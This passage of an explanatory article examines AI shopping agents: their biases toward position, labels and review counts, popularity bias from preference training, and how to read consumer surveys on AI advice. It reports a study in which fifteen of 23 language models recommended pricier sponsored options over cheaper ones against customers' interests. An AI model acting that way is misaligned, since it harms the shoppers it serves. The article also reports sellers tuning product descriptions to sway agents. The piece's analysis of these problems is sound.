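Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so the pictures were not the cause. The preference also changed between versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the bottom row in a preview version to the top row in the official release.

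### Shortcut or sensible habit?

The products were ordinary and the page looked like many others on the web, so this behavior doesn't require an unfamiliar case. Shortcuts explain some of it better. In real shops, products at the top of the page or with an "Overall Pick" label are often better than the rest, but here they were no better because the researchers had assigned both position and label at random. An agent that relied on the label was following a pattern that usually holds, as a sensible human shopper might.

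The preference for a particular column is harder to defend, especially as different models favour different columns. This looks more like underspecification, because developers test whether an agent can find and buy a product, and an agent that favours the second column passes as easily as one that favours the third.

No people took the test, so we don't know whether they would have chosen better. Allouah and colleagues note that human shoppers also favour items near the top and products with endorsements, and that the agents reacted to prices about as strongly as people do in other studies. Someone buying toothpaste might well overlook a rating that is 0.1 stars higher. But a thousand shoppers have different quirks, which partly cancel out, while a thousand copies of one agent share the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two agents chose it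 about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. If most people used the same agent, a routine software update that changed its preferences could ruin a company whose products it stopped choosing.

Sellers can also exploit the agents' habits. The researchers had another AI rewrite one product's description, telling it not to invent features. This made no significant difference in three quarters of the trials, but in some of the others the effect was large. An iPhone cover, for example, gained 23.6 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was buying. Shops have always tailored descriptions to their customers, but this is easier when the customers are AI agents, because only a few models are widely used and anyone can test a sentence on them hundreds of times in an afternoon.

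An agent can also fail because it pursues the wrong goal. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington gave 23 language models situations, such as booking a flight, in which the customer's interests conflicted with the platform's profits. Landes's *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers* reports that fifteen of the models recommended an expensive sponsored option over a cheaper one. More training data would not stop those fifteen models from favouring a sponsor. In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label put agents off, but those agents worked only for the shopper.

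For now, people usually decide for themselves whether to buy what an assistant suggests. In a January 2026 survey of 322 American consumers, no more than 11% were willing to let AI make the decision even for cheap things such as household supplies, according to Gartner (2026). People who check the price themselves will catch some of these errors, but that won't reveal a better product that the assistant never mentioned.

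### New products and rare tastes

A language model can recommend products by choosing from a list of candidates or by producing a name from what it learned in training. The second method fails for products launched after training, because the model has never encountered their names. A shop can fix this by searching its current catalogue first. Even then, new products have few reviews, and the buying agents in the mock shop all preferred products with many. Doubling the number of reviews offset a price increase of 17% to 37%, depending on the model.

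Zhao and colleagues found that training a language model on pairs of chosen and unchosen items pushes it further towards popular items. This makes rare tastes harder to serve.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Take only pairs with one popular and one obscure item, and suppose that users chose the popular one in a share s of them. If the model can't tell the users apart, the training looks for the value of d that minimises

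−s log σ(βd) − (1 − s) log σ(−βd).

Here d is the change in the model's log odds of recommending the popular item instead of the obscure one, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a setting that restrains how far the model moves from its starting point. The minimum is where σ(βd) = s, so the training multiplies the odds by

(s / (1 − s))^(1/β).

With s = 0.8 and β = 1, this stage of training multiplies the odds for the popular item by 4. But the model has usually already learned from the same users' choices in an earlier stage, so it may start with odds of 4 to 1 for the popular item. It then ends with odds of 16 to 1, in effect counting popularity twice. The obscure item's share falls from 20% to 6%, although users still choose it 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, the final odds are 64 to 1, and the obscure item's share is below 2%.

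Real models learn to tell users apart, so the effect is weaker for someone with a long history of unusual choices. It will be strongest for a new customer with unusual tastes, because the model has learned nothing about them. The German news site's much simpler algorithm also did worst with new readers with unusual tastes.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the extra error caused by a shift is at most proportional to how heavily the model relies on a passing circumstance, such as a lockdown or a fashion, multiplied by how much that circumstance differs between the training data and later use. A model that ignores the circumstance therefore has no extra error when it ends. Their fix tries to reduce the model's reliance on such circumstances.

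Their tests used records of past choices, so they don't measure how much an assistant gains when shoppers say what they want. A left-handed cook, for example, can ask for a serrated ceramic knife. Years of clicks might never have revealed that she wanted one, and a search can find it even if hardly anyone else has bought it.

### Regretted purchases

In the autumn of 2026, several surveys seemed to show that people were unhappy with AI's advice. On 23 September, Walk-Morris (2026) reported in *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* on a survey by the review site SmartCustomer. It found that some shoppers regretted following an AI's suggestions, and that most thought AI companies bear at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind those suggestions. SmartCustomer has an interest in the subject because AI summaries compete with review sites for shoppers' attention.

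Six days later, Sandle (2026) reported in *More than half of adults have blamed an algorithm* that a majority of adults had at some time blamed an algorithm for a decision they regretted. The survey covered recommendations of all kinds, including what to watch and read.

"More than half" sounds alarming, but a question about whether something has ever happened depends heavily on how many chances it has had. If each decision has a 5% chance of ending in regret, then after 20 decisions

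1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

of people will have regretted at least one. An assistant that people use every day will do worse on such a question than one they tried once and abandoned, even if its advice is better. And a person may blame the algorithm for a jacket that she would have regretted anyway.

Other surveys look much more favorable. In one reported by Chain Store Age, only 14% of respondents had regretted or returned something that an AI recommended. But this may be a share of all respondents, including people who never bought anything on an AI's advice. If only 40% had done so, the 14% would be 35% of those buyers.

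The research firm Dynata surveyed 1,000 consumers for Akeneo, and 84% of those who had bought something on an AI's recommendation described a positive experience (E-Commerce Times, *Despite Satisfying Advice, Consumer AI Distrust Persists*). That figure leaves out everyone who looked at the suggestions and bought nothing. *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 British and American consumers for Nosto, in which 69% of those who got irrelevant suggestions stopped using the assistant and searched somewhere else. Akeneo and Nosto both sell software to retailers.

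An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose the quality of the advice each participant sees. In a European study from August 2026, people who saw incorrect advice from a shopping assistant felt much more strongly that the service had let them down. Nordqvist (2026), in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*, writes that loss of trust, more than the error alone, may determine whether people keep using the service. In ordinary use, though, people lose trust only after errors they notice, and someone who is happy with the second-best headphones may never notice that the assistant could have recommended a better pair.

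### Six rejections in ten

Broderick (2 November 2026) reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. A shopper who needs one kettle and sees four will reject three of them however good they are, so a 60% rejection rate does not mean that 60% of the suggestions were bad.

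The number of brands that assistants name gives an idea of what rejection rate to expect. According to Storyboard18's *Online shoppers face confusion as ChatGPT and Google AI differ*, ChatGPT named an average of 2.37 brands per query and none in 43% of cases. If the average includes those cases, the answers that did name brands averaged about 4.2. A shopper who bought one product from every such list would reject 76% of the suggestions. The figure would be about 85% for Google's AI Overviews, which name more brands. A 60% rejection rate would therefore be very good for lists like these, but poor if each shopper saw only one product at a time.

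Shoppers also reject suggestions for reasons other than a bad recommendation. A shopper may already own the product, find it cheaper under another name, or decide after reading about it that she doesn't need one. An assistant that helps her avoid a bad purchase has worked as intended. People reject other suggestions after checking them. In research by PSE Consulting, 92% said they read customer reviews before buying something that an AI tool had suggested (TechRound).

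The worse assistant can even have the lower rejection rate. Suppose one assistant suggests four coats, and the shopper buys one and wears it for years. Another suggests a single coat, which she buys and sends back a week later. The first assistant's rejection rate is 75% and the second's is zero.

People also reject most of what other people recommend. Readers of the Norwegian newspaper VG clicked on only about 2% of the articles that editors had placed in front of them. Clicking is different from buying, so this figure isn't a standard for shopping assistants, but it shows that we can learn little from a raw rejection rate. Surveys of trust don't solve this problem either. Bizrate Insights found that 54% of shoppers trust recommendations from friends or family and 15% trust AI summaries of reviews, but people often turn down their friends' suggestions.

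Sales figures have a different weakness. According to LSU's experts, preliminary data from Black Friday 2025 showed that shoppers who used an AI assistant were 60% more likely to buy. But people who ask an assistant about boots probably want boots already, and many would have bought them without its help.

A useful study would randomly assign people with the same shopping task and catalogue to the assistant, the shop's older search and recommendations, or a human salesperson. Each would offer the same number of products. A month later, researchers would ask people whether they still had what they bought and were happy with it. Half of the tasks should be unusual, such as finding shoes for someone with one foot larger than the other. If the assistant did worse than the salesperson only on the unusual tasks, unfamiliarity would be a likely cause.

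*ConvApparel* (2026) had participants shop for clothes by talking to one of two AI recommenders, one meant to be good and the other bad. More participants found something they would consider buying with the good one, and they rated it as more responsive. But a deliberately bad recommender is a low standard to beat, and the study did not include an older recommender or a human salesperson for comparison. Most conversations lasted three turns or fewer, and those with the bad recommender ended slightly sooner. A company that assumed short conversations meant customers had quickly found what they wanted would therefore have preferred the bad recommender.
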